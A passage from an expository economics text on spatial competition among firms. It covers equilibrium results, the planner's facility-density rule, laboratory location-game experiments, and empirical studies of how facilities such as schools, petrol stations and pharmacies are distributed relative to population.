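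Frongillo and colleagues let firms locate anywhere, not just at a finite list of sites, as long as consumers' first choices form a finite set and almost every consumer has only one. This covers a street where people live in a few villages and firms may build between them. When k is greater than 1/p, every pure equilibrium has at least one firm at each first-choice site and none anywhere else. If one of these sites were empty, the firm with the smallest share, at most 1/k, could move there and win at least p.

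They were also the first to show how quickly the firms' distribution approaches the consumers'. The difference is O(1/k), meaning that it shrinks at least as fast as some constant divided by k. For pure equilibria, a short argument shows why. Let site i be the first choice of a share λᵢ of consumers and have nᵢ firms. A firm at site i would get at least λⱼ/(nⱼ + 1) at site j, so at equilibrium

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{n_j+1}\le\frac{\lambda_i}{n_i}.$$

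Combining these inequalities for all S sites gives

$$\lambda_i k-1\;\le\; n_i\;\le\;\lambda_i\,(k+S-1).$$

Dividing by k shows that each site's share of firms differs from its share of consumers by at most a constant over k. In the example of the three towns above, if there are 100 firms, town C must have between 74 and 76 firms.

Núñez and Scarsini had proved convergence for symmetric mixed equilibria in *Large Spatial Competition* (2017), with consumers spread over a general space and firms limited to a finite list of sites. The result still holds if firms don't know exactly how many rivals they have. Frongillo and colleagues added a rate here too, showing that with enough firms, the probability that a firm chooses a site is within 1/k of that site's share of consumers. This requires more than 700 firms if the least popular site has 10% of consumers.

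Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that convergence to consumer density holds much more generally, including when first choices form a continuum. For pure equilibria, the evenly populated street is a counterexample. Hayashi and Tsuge's conditions allow a long row of evenly spaced locations, with single firms in most of the left half and pairs in the right half. However many firms there are, about two-thirds of them are then in the right half, which has only half the consumers. So on a continuous street, convergence to consumer density is a result about symmetric mixed equilibria.

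### The planner's rule

A planner with many facilities also puts more of them where more people live, but less than in proportion. To derive the rule in d dimensions, let f be the density of consumers, with a total of 1, and let ρ be the share of facilities per unit of space, so that there are kρ facilities per unit. If facilities are regularly spaced within each neighbourhood, a catchment has a size of 1/(kρ). Distances grow with the d-th root of size, so the average distance to a facility is θ(kρ)^(−1/d), where θ is a constant that depends on the shape of the catchments. Total travel is

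$$C=\theta\,k^{-1/d}\int \frac{f(x)}{\rho(x)^{1/d}}\,dx .$$

An extra facility at x reduces this total by an amount proportional to f(x)/ρ(x)^(1+1/d). At the optimum, this saving must be the same everywhere, because otherwise the planner could reduce travel by shifting facilities towards places where it is larger. Solving for ρ gives

$$\rho(x)\;\propto\; f(x)^{\,d/(d+1)} .$$

The exponent is 1/2 on a line and 2/3 in a plane. Brancolini, Buttazzo and colleagues prove in *Long-term planning versus short-term planning in the asymptotical location problem* that the k-median placement follows this rule as k grows. An equivalent problem arises in data compression, where an engineer chooses k values to represent a continuous signal with as little error as possible. Quattrocchi (2024) gives a short derivation for that setting in *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures*.

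If firms follow consumers, a city with eight times the population density of the countryside has eight times as many facilities per square kilometre. A planner would give it only four times as many. In both cases people in the countryside travel further than people in the city, but the difference is smaller under the planner's placement.

When firms are spread in proportion to consumer density, every facility has about the same number of customers, but customers in sparse areas travel further. An extra facility there saves more travel than one in a crowded area, where the second-nearest facility is hardly further than the nearest. When the price is fixed, a firm earns nothing from that saving. Under the planner's rule, the total distance customers travel is the same for every facility, so facilities in sparse areas have fewer customers.

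Dodds (2025), in *Optimal Supply Networks III*, describes a numerical test that Gastner and Newman published in 2006. They used 2000 US census data and a computer search to place 5,000 hypothetical facilities in the 48 contiguous states, making the average distance to the nearest facility as small as the search could. The density of facilities rose as population density to the power 0.66, almost exactly the predicted 2/3. The derivation assumes that population density changes little within a catchment and that catchments have similar shapes. Neither is exactly true of the United States, so the agreement suggests that the rule can still hold when these assumptions are only approximately true. The result also provides a benchmark for the exponents that researchers measure for real facilities.

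For evenly spread consumers in a plane, the best pattern is a honeycomb, with a facility at the centre of each regular hexagon. Fournier and Scarsini credit this result to Lösch and to Bollobás and Stern. With hexagons of one square kilometre, consumers are on average 377 metres from the nearest facility. With squares of the same area, the average is 383 metres, so the exact pattern matters much less than the number of facilities in a given area.

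The rule also assumes that any facility can serve any number of people. Quattrocchi shows that if every facility must serve the same number, as clinics with equal staff might, the planner's facilities follow consumer density too. Competition then leads to the same number of facilities in each area as the planner would choose, though not necessarily in the same places.

The k-median benchmark is also demanding because the planner chooses all k sites at once. Suppose a town opens facilities one at a time on an evenly populated street, each time choosing the best new site. It puts the first at 1/2 and the second at 1/6 or 5/6. Total travel with two facilities is 1/6, a third more than the minimum. Adding the third facility gives the optimal placement for three. Brancolini and colleagues proved that the ratio between total travel under sequential placement and the optimum has no limit as k grows.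 Part of the gap between a real market and the k-median placement may therefore come from opening facilities in sequence, which a public authority would often have to do as well.

### When half the space holds 90% of consumers

Suppose 90% of consumers live in one half of a region and 10% in the other half, evenly spread within each. On a line, the density in the first half is nine times the density in the second, so the planner puts three times as many facilities there. For a 100-kilometre road with 100 facilities, the two rules give:

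| | Facilities in dense half | Facilities in sparse half | Average distance, dense half | Average distance, sparse half | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching consumer density | 90 | 10 | 139 m | 1,250 m | 250 m |
| Planner's rule | 75 | 25 | 167 m | 500 m | 200 m |

Placing facilities in proportion to consumer density results in 25% more travel than the optimal placement. Switching to the optimal placement makes the average journey 28 metres longer for the 90% of consumers in the dense half and 750 metres shorter for the 10% in the other half.

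In a plane, the planner puts 81% of facilities in the dense half, much closer to the 90% that would match consumers. The difference in travel is also much smaller. From the formula for total travel, the ratio is

$$\frac{\int f^{1/2}\,dx}{\left(\int f^{2/3}\,dx\right)^{3/2}}=\frac{0.894}{0.869}\approx1.03,$$

where the region has an area of 1 and f is 1.8 in one half and 0.2 in the other. Matching consumer density therefore costs only about 3% more than the optimum.

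These figures assume regular spacing within each half. In a mixed equilibrium, firms choose independently, so some end up close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. On a line with a local density of kρ facilities, the chance of finding no facility within a distance r on either side is e^(−2kρr). The average distance to the nearest one is therefore 1/(2kρ), compared with 1/(4kρ) for regular spacing. Random placement doubles total travel because long gaps contain more people than short ones, and those people travel further.

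In a plane, the same calculation uses the area of a circle, so the chance that no facility lies within distance r of a consumer is e^(−πkρr²). The average distance is 1/(2√(kρ)), which is 33% more than in a honeycomb arrangement. A large gap between facilities matters less in a plane than on a line because a consumer can find facilities in more directions.

| Placement of facilities | Travel relative to optimum, line | Travel relative to optimum, plane |
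|---|---|---|
| Planner's rule, regular spacing | 1 | 1 |
| Matching consumers, regular spacing | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Matching consumers, independent and random | 2.50 | 1.36 |
| Same density everywhere, regular spacing | 1.25 | 1.15 |

These ratios are calculations, not a published price of anarchy. They assume many facilities in both halves and firms that match consumer density exactly. The regularly spaced placement may not be an equilibrium. The random placement has better support on a line, where Osborne and Pitchik's theorem applies if the jump in density is smoothed into a steep slope, but the theorem doesn't cover a plane.

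The last row of the table shows that on a line, total travel is the same whether firms follow consumers or ignore where they live. With regular spacing on a street of length 1, it is 1/(4k) under either rule for any density that is positive everywhere. The planner's exponent of 1/2 is halfway between 0, which ignores consumers, and 1, which matches them. In a plane the planner's exponent is closer to 1, so following consumers works better than ignoring them.

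Placing facilities in proportion to consumer density performs worse as consumers become more concentrated. If 99% of people live in 1% of the space and facilities are regularly spaced within each area, total travel distance is about 25 times the optimum on a line and 1.5 times in a plane. Neither ratio has an upper limit, so the factor of 2 for evenly spread consumers does not apply to a market with a dense centre and a large, sparsely populated hinterland. Random placement would double the ratio on a line.

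### When firms fill every site

All these comparisons assume that there is always a new site for a facility. If the list of sites is finite, the planner can eventually fill them all. Every consumer then has a facility at their first-choice site, and adding more saves no travel.

If k is greater than 1/p, every pure equilibrium puts a firm at every first-choice site. If consumers rank sites by distance, total travel is then as low as the sites allow, and the price of anarchy is exactly 1 whenever an equilibrium exists. This holds even though firms locate according to where consumers are rather than by the planner's rule. Fifteen firms in a large town and two in a small one can serve consumers just as well as one in each, but the social cost leaves out the expense of the duplicate shops.

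If consumers live exactly at the sites, as in the three towns, filling every site reduces travel to zero. The ratio is then zero divided by zero, so the number of extra kilometres is a better measure. With fewer firms, the ratio can be infinite. In the three-town example, three firms are in equilibrium if they all locate in C, because each serves a third of the market and would serve only a quarter if it moved to A or B. The average consumer then travels 2.35 kilometres, while a planner with three facilities would put one in each town and nobody would travel.

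In a mixed equilibrium a site can still be empty by chance, but this quickly becomes very unlikely as the number of firms grows. If each of 100 firms independently chose a town with probability 10%, the town would have no firm about once in 38,000 times.

Whether a market is "large" in this sense depends on the number of firms per site. Twenty chemists choosing among three shopping centres will probably fill them all, in which case no other placement would bring shops closer to consumers. If they choose among thousands of street addresses instead, the market is closer to the continuous model, where firms that follow consumers can leave sparse areas with too few shops.

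## Laboratory experiments

The theory predicts where firms would locate in equilibrium, but not whether people would reach that equilibrium. Economists test this by paying people, often students, to play location games. The players choose sites on a screen, software determines where each simulated consumer buys, and the players earn money in proportion to their sales or profits. Few of these studies report how far consumers would travel. Unless a study is named as the source, the travel figures below are calculated from simplified versions of the players' placements.

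### Two players, with and without communication

In Brown-Kruse, Cronshaw and Schenk's *Theory and Experiments on Spatial Competition* (1993), pairs of players simultaneously chose points on an evenly populated street over many rounds, with prices fixed. According to the Experimental Economics Center's *Experiments on Product Differentiation* (2006), the experimenters decided when to stop by drawing a ball from an urn in which one ball in eight was red, and a red ball closed the market. Players therefore never knew which round would be the last, and could always expect seven more on average.

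Without communication, most players located at the centre. In sessions where players could message each other, most pairs located at 1/4 and 3/4, the socially optimal placement, although nothing forced them to keep an agreement.

They had a financial reason to do so, because consumers in this experiment bought less when they had to travel further. Suppose a consumer at distance z buys 1 − sz units, and s is small enough that everyone buys something. The two firms' joint sales are then

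$$1-s\,C,$$

where C is total travel. The placement that minimises travel therefore also maximises joint sales, and at a fixed price with constant costs it maximises joint profit too.

If s is 1/2, each firm sells 0.469 at the quarter points and 0.438 at the centre. A player who breaks the agreement and moves next to the rival sells 0.609 in that round, a gain of 0.14. But if both players then stay at the centre, the one who broke the agreement sells 0.031 less than under the agreement in every later round, or about 0.22 less over the seven rounds expected. The threat of moving to the centre can therefore deter players from breaking the agreement. Players who couldn't communicate could have used the same threat, but most of them still located at the centre.

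In the basic location game, where everyone buys the same amount, this threat would not work. Each firm gets half the market whether both are at the centre or at the quarter points, so a player loses nothing when cooperation ends. The experiment shows that people can find the planner's placement when they earn more by doing so. This is a weaker result than showing that communication makes competition efficient.

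Brown-Kruse and Schenk (2000), in *Location, cooperation and communication*, also studied streets where consumers cluster around one or two peaks. According to Dix and Auerbach in *Myopia in dynamic spatial games*, players on these streets had trouble reaching the most profitable placement even when they could communicate. Players did better when they could choose only between the centre and one edge, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working out where to go. Communication helped more than limiting the choices did.

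### Three players

Three firms have no pure equilibrium on this street. In *Spatial Competition with Three Firms*, Collins and Sherstyuk (2000) therefore compared players' choices with the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each firm picks a point at random from the middle half of the street. The choices were broadly consistent with this prediction but significantly more spread out. Collins and Sherstyuk considered inexperience, play that was only approximately in equilibrium, and risk aversion as explanations.

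Risk aversion could have this effect because two rivals may locate close by on either side of a firm at the centre and leave it with almost no customers. If both rivals stay within the middle half, a firm at 1/4 is almost certain to serve at least a quarter of the market. A risk-averse player might accept a lower average share for that security.

A wider spread can also help consumers. If each of three firms picks a random point between a and 1 − a, expected total travel is

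$$0.15-0.1a+0.6a^2 .$$

If the firms spread over the middle 70% of the street instead of the middle half, travel falls from 1.95 to 1.78 times the planner's minimum. Widening their range stops reducing travel once it comes within 1/12 of the street's length of each end, because firms then locate too close to the ends.

### Four players

The four-firm game has exactly one pure equilibrium, with two firms at 1/4 and two at 3/4. Huck, Müller and Vriend (2002) tested this prediction in *The East End, the West End, and King's Cross*, using evenly spread consumers who always bought the same amount. Play did not converge to the equilibrium. Choices formed three clusters, one near each equilibrium location and one at the centre, and the central cluster became more prominent over time.

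Suppose, as a simplification, that one player is at 1/4, two are at 1/2 and one is at 3/4. Total travel is then

$$\tfrac12\left[2\left(\tfrac14\right)^2+4\left(\tfrac18\right)^2\right]=\tfrac{3}{32}.$$

This distance is less than the 1/8 that consumers travel in equilibrium but more than the 1/16 under the planner's placement. Consumers would gain if the players failed to reach equilibrium in this way, because the four firms would occupy three points instead of two. The placement is not stable, however, because either firm at the centre serves an eighth of the market and could nearly double its share by moving just outside one of the outer firms.

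The calculation assumes that all three points are occupied in every round. A chart of everyone's choices can show three clusters even if one of the points is often empty. If each of the four players independently chose one of the three points with equal probability, all three would be occupied in only 44% of rounds, and average travel over all rounds would be 0.133, slightly worse than in equilibrium. Determining whether consumers gained therefore requires the four locations in each round, not just the overall distribution of choices.

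Huck and colleagues relate the clusters to best-response dynamics, in which each player moves to the best reply to the others' current locations. Hanaki, Tanimura and Vriend (2017), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Revisited*, simulated this process by having every player choose a best reply to the others' previous locations in each round, picking at random if several were equally good. One time in a thousand, a player chose any site at random instead.

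These players spend nearly all their time near the centre. On a street with 3,001 sites, four players were on average no more than 8 sites from the centre in 90% of rounds, whereas in equilibrium each would be 750 sites away. The results cover 30 runs of 100 million rounds each.

Suppose all four players are at the centre. Each does best by moving one step to either side, so they may split into two groups. In the next round, the best reply is to move just outside one of the groups, so both groups drift outwards. But the two sides are equally good, so each player picks one at random. In any round, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four pick the same side. The longer part of the street is then on their inner side, so they move back to the centre together, one step at a time. The players drift outwards for only about eight rounds on average before turning back, so on a street with thousands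 of sites they never get far from the centre.

Even if the players started in equilibrium, they would soon leave it. A firm in one of the pairs serves a quarter of the market and would serve the same share anywhere between the two pairs, so a player who chooses randomly among equally good sites is likely to move.

Hanaki and colleagues calculate that total travel approaches 1/4 as the number of sites grows, twice the equilibrium figure for four players. The planner's placement of k firms gives total travel of 1/(4k), so k firms clustered at the centre cause k times the minimum travel. For eight firms the ratio is 8, while the price of anarchy for eight firms on a street is only 2. The price of anarchy applies only to equilibria, so it does not limit total travel when players never reach one.

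Hanaki and colleagues proved that three players cluster near the centre, and that four do too under conditions on how rare random moves are. For larger groups, they rely on simulations and a conjecture. The rule helps explain why the cluster at the centre grew in the laboratory, but not why players kept returning to the equilibrium locations.

In *Hotelling revisits the lab*, Kephart and Friedman (2015) found that four players again failed to converge to the equilibrium when they chose locations simultaneously in separate rounds. They clearly converged towards it in continuous time, when they could move at any moment.

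One possible reason is that players in continuous time respond to where rivals are now, while in simultaneous rounds those rivals may be about to leave. This can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated players of Hanaki and colleagues also clustered near the centre when only one moved at a time. Convergence also doesn't always benefit consumers, since it would shorten their journeys if four firms had been at the centre but lengthen them if the firms had occupied all three points.

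### Location followed by price

Firms that choose locations and then prices have a reason to keep apart. Barreda-Tarrazona, García-Gallego and colleagues (2011), in *An experiment on spatial competition with endogenous pricing*, found that pairs of players consistently located closer together than in the equilibrium for risk-neutral players. Their prices suggested that they were trying to collude. The main results held whether individuals or groups made the decisions, and whether the street had an odd or even number of sites.

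Bonein and Turolla (2023), in *Spatial competition with demand uncertainty*, used the same game with 324 students. The street has sites numbered 1 to 7, with a simulated consumer at each. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and travelling from one site to the next costs 1. A consumer buys from the firm with the lower total cost, or from neither if both totals exceed 10.

Each student played six markets of five rounds, with a new rival in each market. The two players chose their sites simultaneously at the start of a market, saw each other's choice, and then set prices in every round. After each round they learned their own sales and profit and the rival's price. Students received one euro for every 25 units of profit. Equilibrium play would have earned €29.40 over the 30 rounds, but average earnings were well below that.

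Bonein and Turolla also tested what happens when firms don't know where demand will be. In two versions of the game, the software moved all seven consumers by a random number of sites after the players chose locations but before they set prices. The table shows the distance between the two firms, in sites.

| Consumers' positions | Predicted distance | Average distance observed |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 4 | 1.01 |
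| Shifted by up to 2 sites | 4 | 1.54 |
| Shifted by up to 4 sites | 6 | 2.10 |

Players located much closer together than predicted in all three versions, but further apart when demand was more uncertain. If demand may shift, a central site no longer guarantees more customers, but distance from the rival still reduces price competition. The streets with uncertain demand also had more sites, so Bonein and Turolla ran another version with 15 sites and known demand. The average distance in that version was 1.29, not significantly different from the 1.01 on the shorter street.

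The experimenters measured each student's attitude to risk in a separate lottery experiment. When consumers could shift by up to 4 sites, pairs of risk-neutral and risk-loving players moved further apart, as predicted. The most risk-averse pairs moved closer together, but this result was barely significant and came from few observations.

With known demand, the equilibrium in this game coincides with the planner's placement, unlike in the fixed-price game. The firms locate at sites 2 and 6 and each charge 7. If all seven consumers use the nearest firm, they travel 6 steps in total, and no other placement of two firms gives a lower total. But in 32% of markets both players located at site 4, which raises total travel to 12. The next most common pair, sites 3 and 4, raises it to 9.

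Consumers may still be better off when both firms are at site 4. The equilibrium price there is only 1, so the seven consumers would pay 7 for the goods and 12 for travel, or 19 in total. With firms at sites 2 and 6 charging 7, they would pay 49 for the goods and 6 for travel, or 55. Actual prices could differ from these predictions, but Bonein and Turolla found higher prices when firms were further apart.

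Simulations suggest that foresight affects where firms locate. *Agents playing Hotelling's game* (van Leeuwen and Lijesen, 2015) describes an earlier model in which shops first move to gain market share and only then adjust their prices. These shops always end up close together with very low revenues. In the paper's own model, shops respond strategically to each other in both stages, and the simulation reproduces the theoretical equilibrium. Like the shops in the earlier model, players might cluster because they give too little thought to later price competition, although risk aversion could also explain the clustering.

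### Equilibrium and efficiency are separate questions

The next table compares travel in simplified versions of the laboratory results with travel in equilibrium, both as multiples of the planner's minimum. The first two rows use the equilibrium of a single round.

| Game | Players' locations, simplified | Travel | Travel in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, no communication | Both at the centre | 2 | 2 |
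| Two players, communication | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1 | 2 |
| Three players | Random over the middle 70% | 1.78 | 1.95 |
| Four players, separate rounds | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Four players, separate rounds | Each at 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 at random | 2.14 | 2 |
| Four players, continuous time | Two at 1/4, two at 3/4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two players who also set prices | Both at the centre | 2 | 1 |

Experiments are well suited to testing whether people reach an equilibrium and what helps them do so. Because the experimenter controls the rules, a difference in results between sessions with and without communication, or between sessions played in separate rounds and in continuous time, is good evidence that the change in rules caused it.

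The experiments provide much weaker evidence about the efficiency of real markets. The ratios in the table depend on the street as well as the players. In the earlier two-town example, the same tendency to meet in the middle would produce a ratio of about 1,000. The simulated consumers follow a fixed rule, so the experiments can't test whether people use the nearest shop. Bonein and Turolla mention a 2005 experiment by Camacho-Cuena and colleagues as an exception, because consumers' locations were also chosen within the game. Players in repeated location games can usually move at no cost, whereas a real shop may stay in a bad location for years.

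Dix and Auerbach compared travel with the planner's optimum. Their experiment imitated ride-hailing drivers waiting for passengers. In each of 18 sessions, five players took turns moving at most one square on a 21-by-21 grid. Each player's pay depended on the average number of squares closest to that player and came to about $20. Players could use a calculator to see how many squares any placement would give them.

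In 60% of 2,178 moves, players chose the option that immediately gave them the most squares. They rarely used the calculator to consider how rivals might respond, and in 82% of calculations they left every rival in place. In 307 moves, players calculated the best immediate move but chose a different one, which might indicate that they were thinking ahead. Players who did this more often earned no more than the others.

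The players started from a fairly efficient placement, and their early moves reduced average travel further. Simulated players who always made the best immediate move usually reached or came close to the optimum, while the real players' placements remained substantially less efficient.

But the design made efficiency easier to achieve than on a street. Two players couldn't occupy the same square, which ruled out the pairs that cause excess travel in equilibrium on an evenly populated street. Eight fixed computer players around the edge of the grid also removed most of the incentive to move inwards.

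Dix and Auerbach then simulated 60 drivers on the road network of Oldenburg, Germany, which has 6,105 junctions. In an approximately optimal placement, the average distance from a junction to the nearest driver was 480 metres. When the drivers started from a poor placement, with an average about three times as long, and always made the best immediate move, the average fell to 55% above this 480-metre benchmark. They then repeated a cycle of placements without reaching an equilibrium. When the drivers started from the approximately optimal placement, the average distance rose by 8% over 1,000 moves. Both averages may be further above the true optimum, since the benchmark is only approximate.

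Part of the excess came from drivers at the edge of the city, who could move inwards without losing the passengers behind them. When Dix and Auerbach fixed the 14 outermost drivers at their positions in the approximately optimal placement and started the other 46 at random, the excess fell from 34% to 20%.

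## Where real facilities stand

Some researchers compare real facilities with a planner's placement by counting facilities in areas of different population density and checking whether the pattern fits the planner's two-thirds rule. Xu and colleagues instead simulated moving the facilities of six cities to better sites and calculated how much travel this would save. Counts exist for many more places, but they don't show how far people travel.

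### Facilities and population density

The benchmark for facility counts comes from 5,000 hypothetical US facilities that Gastner and Newman placed by computer. The density of these facilities rose as population density to the power 0.66. In *Optimal design of spatial distribution networks*, they worried that their method might have produced part of this pattern, because they had calculated both densities by dividing by the area of the same catchment, which tends to make the two rise together.

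They therefore ran another test with cartograms, maps that enlarge crowded regions and shrink empty ones. They scaled the map by population density raised to various powers, and looked for the power that made the facilities' catchments most equal in size. The best power was at or close to 2/3. For 5,000 points scattered at random in proportion to population, it was 1, as expected, but the catchments still varied more in size than those of the facilities. An optimal placement therefore has regular spacing as well as the right density in each area, and the exponent measures only the density.

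*Scaling laws between population and facility densities* (Um, Son and colleagues, 2009), which Dodds reproduces in part, reports exponents for real facilities. The exponents come from counts of facilities and residents in each county of the United States and South Korea, or in each state or province for some types of facility. An exponent of 1 means that the number of facilities is proportional to population.

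| United States | Exponent | South Korea | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulatory hospital | 1.13 | Bank | 1.18 |
| Beauty care | 1.08 | Parking place | 1.13 |
| Laundry | 1.05 | Primary clinic | 1.09 |
| Car repair | 0.99 | Hospital | 0.96 |
| Private school | 0.95 | University or college | 0.93 |
| Restaurant | 0.93 | Market place | 0.87 |
| Accommodation | 0.89 | Secondary school | 0.77 |
| Bank | 0.88 | Primary school | 0.77 |
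| Petrol station | 0.86 | Social welfare organisation | 0.75 |
| Death care | 0.79 | Police station | 0.71 |
| Fire station | 0.78 | Government office | 0.70 |
| Police station | 0.71 | Fire station | 0.60 |
| Public school | 0.69 | Public health centre | 0.09 |

By these figures, a US county with eight times the population density of another has about ten times as many ambulatory hospitals per square kilometre, six times as many petrol stations and four times as many public schools. Um and colleagues separate commercial facilities from public ones at an exponent of 0.8, with commercial facilities above it, but they chose that threshold from the same data. South Korea's public health centres are spread almost evenly regardless of population, because they are meant to serve remote places that have no hospital.

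### A model with exponents of 1 and 2/3

Um and colleagues explain the two groups with a model in which everyone uses the nearest facility and facilities move one at a time. Commercial facilities with few customers move next to ones with many until all have about the same number, n. An area with population density ρ then has ρ/n facilities per square kilometre, so the exponent is 1.

For public facilities, the government adds up the distance that people travel to each one. It repeatedly moves the facility with the smallest total next to the one with the largest, until the totals are equal. If the population density is ρ, a catchment of area s has ρs residents, who travel an average distance proportional to √s, so the total is proportional to ρs^(3/2). If this total is the same everywhere, s is proportional to ρ^(−2/3), and the density of facilities, 1/s, is proportional to ρ^(2/3).

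Facilities with mixed aims equalise n⟨r⟩^β, where ⟨r⟩ is the average distance to the facility and β runs from 0 for purely commercial to 1 for purely public. The exponent is then

$$\alpha=\frac{2}{2+\beta}.$$

US petrol stations, with an exponent of 0.86, would have a β of 0.33. But the model can't produce an exponent above 1 or below 2/3, so it can't fit South Korea's banks and fire stations, among others.

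The commercial version can also stop before reaching an equilibrium. Two shops at the quarter points of an evenly populated street have equal numbers of customers, so neither would move in the model, although each would gain by moving in the location game. Equal sales are therefore compatible with both the planner's placement and the crowded one.

US public schools can have an exponent of 1 even though they are not firms competing for customers. Their overall exponent is 0.69, but Um and colleagues found about 2/3 in counties with fewer than 100 people per square kilometre and about 1 in denser ones. At that threshold, one school covers about 33 square kilometres, so pupils live within roughly 3 kilometres of it. Um and colleagues note that below that distance, public schools are distributed much like private ones. Limited capacity could also produce an exponent of 1, since a planner who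 needs schools of equal size has to place them in proportion to the number of pupils.

### The same facility in rich and poor counties

If the exponent depended only on a facility's purpose, it should be the same in rich and poor areas. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Multi-scaling mix and non-universality between population and facility density*, using Chinese county data from 2001 to 2007 on about 60,500 hospitals, 56,300 post offices, 309,200 schools and 5,000 theatres. The average exponents were 0.71 for post offices, 0.77 for hospitals, 0.83 for schools and 0.96 for theatres.

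They then divided the counties into four classes by GDP per head. For all four types of facility, the exponent rose with income in every year. It ranged from about 0.6 to 1 for schools and hospitals, which is nearly the whole range between Um and colleagues' exponents for public and commercial facilities. It stayed between about 0.7 and 0.85 for post offices and near 0.9 for theatres. The correlation between income and population density was below 0.25, so the richer counties were not simply the denser ones.

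Qian and colleagues suggest that a facility with mixed aims pays more attention to profit where people have more to spend. In their version of the model, facilities equalise

$$\lambda\, m\, n+(1-\lambda)\,n\langle r\rangle ,$$

where m is spending per person and λ is the weight on profit. When m is large, the first term dominates and the exponent approaches 1. A purely public facility (λ = 0) ignores spending altogether. For a purely commercial one (λ = 1), spending affects how many facilities there are but not the exponent. This would account for the narrower ranges for post offices and theatres. Simulations reproduced the pattern, but the data contain no direct evidence about what the people who chose the sites were trying to achieve.

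### How little the exponent matters for travel

Even a correctly measured exponent is a poor guide to travel. In the earlier example, where 90% of a region's people live in one half, regularly spaced facilities with an exponent of 1 lead to about 3% more travel than the optimum, and those with an exponent of 0.86, as for US petrol stations, lead to 1% more.

The arrangement of facilities within each half matters much more. Random placement raises the excess from 3% to 36%, and regularly spaced pairs, which leave half as many separate sites, raise it to about 46%. The exponent is 1 in all three cases. County counts don't show the arrangement, because two pharmacies on the same corner count the same as two at opposite ends of the county.

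### Six cities compared with a computed optimum

In *Deconstructing laws of accessibility and facility distribution in cities*, Xu, Olmos and colleagues (2020) compared actual travel distances with the k-median benchmark, which they call the p-median. They studied ten types of facility in Boston, Los Angeles, New York, Doha, Dubai and Riyadh.

They divided each city into blocks of about one square kilometre, with population figures for 2015. Facility locations came from the Foursquare app and roads from OpenStreetMap. For each type of facility, they counted the blocks that had at least one, then used an efficient search algorithm to choose the same number of blocks so as to minimise residents' total distance by road to the nearest facility.

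The average distance to the nearest bank, pharmacy, school, park or bar was 2 to 2.5 times what it would be under the computed optimum. If average distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of facilities, as it is on an evenly populated plane, a planner could match the actual distances with a quarter of the facilities or fewer. Of the ten facility types, fire stations were closest to optimal, and banks and schools were furthest from it.

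These figures don't isolate the effect of competition. Schools and parks, which public bodies often provide, did about as badly as banks and bars. The number of facilities also affects the ratio. Xu and colleagues tested two rules, placing facilities in random blocks and in blocks weighted by population. In every city except Los Angeles, both rules did worst for intermediate numbers of facilities. When there are few facilities, putting them in crowded blocks saves most of the travel, and when there are very many, most blocks have one. Fire stations may look better placed than banks partly because there are fewer of them. In most cities the actual placement did better than one of the two rules and worse than the other, but in Riyadh it did worse than even random placement.

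The benchmark also measures every journey from home. Most of Boston's facilities are near the centre, where fewer people live. A lunch bar there may suit office workers even if it is badly placed for residents. People don't always use the nearest facility, so the figures measure access rather than actual journeys.

Other features of the method make the gap look smaller. The method counts several banks in one block as a single facility, so the comparison leaves out any duplication within about a kilometre, including the side-by-side pairs that location games predict. If every occupied block had two banks, a planner who could place them all separately would have twice as many sites, which would reduce travel by another 29% on an evenly populated plane. The search algorithm may also have missed the true optimum, in which case the real gap is larger.

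A ratio of 2 can still mean a short distance. New York has schools in 74% of its populated blocks, so most residents live close to one under either placement. Boston has hospitals in only 11% of its populated blocks, and the losses there follow a clear geographical pattern. Residents of the central, southern and north-eastern areas tend to live closer to a hospital than they would under the optimum, while those in the north, south-west and south-east tend to live further away. Xu and colleagues note that this pattern somewhat resembles the distribution of wealth.

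They also found that a planner can't rely on straight-line distances in a city. A placement that minimised straight-line distance gave road distances similar to those of the existing facilities, and much longer than those of a placement designed for the road network.

Within these cities, no single exponent linked facilities to population. For hospitals, the exponent differed from city to city, and population density explained less than half the variation in most of them. The exponent for optimal placements was close to 2/3 only when facilities occupied fewer than about 20% of populated blocks. With more facilities, the exponent fell because the best blocks were already full. An exponent below 2/3 can therefore be optimal in a city with many shops.

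### Petrol stations

In *Maximum Or Minimum Differentiation?*, Netz and Taylor (2002) studied how close petrol stations in the Los Angeles area stood to their competitors. Stations tended to be further from their rivals where competition was stronger, after allowing for market conditions, differences in what the stations offered, and the tendency of neighbouring places to be alike. The working paper of the same title measures competition by the number of stations in a market, the share that are independent and the share that belong to the same brand.

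This is more consistent with models in which firms locate apart to avoid price competition than with the two-firm, fixed-price game. It doesn't show that drivers travel less, since rivals can also be too far apart to minimize travel.

Neighbouring gas stations do not always belong to rivals. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Twin Chevron gas stations corner the market at intersection* (2014) that one man owned two Chevron stations facing each other across a street, the second of which he had opened 15 months earlier. On a map that doesn't show owners, the pair would look like the crowding that Hotelling predicted.

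### Pharmacies

In many countries the government controls medicine prices, so pharmacies fit the fixed-price game better than petrol stations do. Many governments also control where pharmacies open. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Regulated Pharmacy Markets* (Jokelainen, Markkanen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19 of the 27 EU countries regulate the number of pharmacies and 22 regulate their location.

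Finland restricts pharmacy entry and fixes prices. Jokelainen and colleagues estimated how travel time affects people's choice of pharmacy and what a pharmacy costs to run, then simulated free entry with prices still fixed. In the simulation, the number of pharmacies rose from 822 to 2,276, mostly in cities that already had some, while a few sparsely populated areas lost theirs. Consumers gained €68 million a year, or 14%, and 98% of the population were better off. But sales rose by 8% while fixed costs rose by 188%, and pharmacies and the government together lost more than consumers gained, so total welfare fell by €76 million, or 7%.

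The price of anarchy can't settle whether so many pharmacies are worth having, because it takes their number as given.

Sweden opened its pharmacy market in 2009 and kept its price controls. *Geographical accessibility to pharmaceutical*, by the government agency Tillväxtanalys, found that most new pharmacies opened where access was already good. The number of people in remote areas living more than 30 minutes from a pharmacy fell, but only because the population there had shrunk. This is expected if firms locate near customers and earn nothing extra for shortening long journeys.

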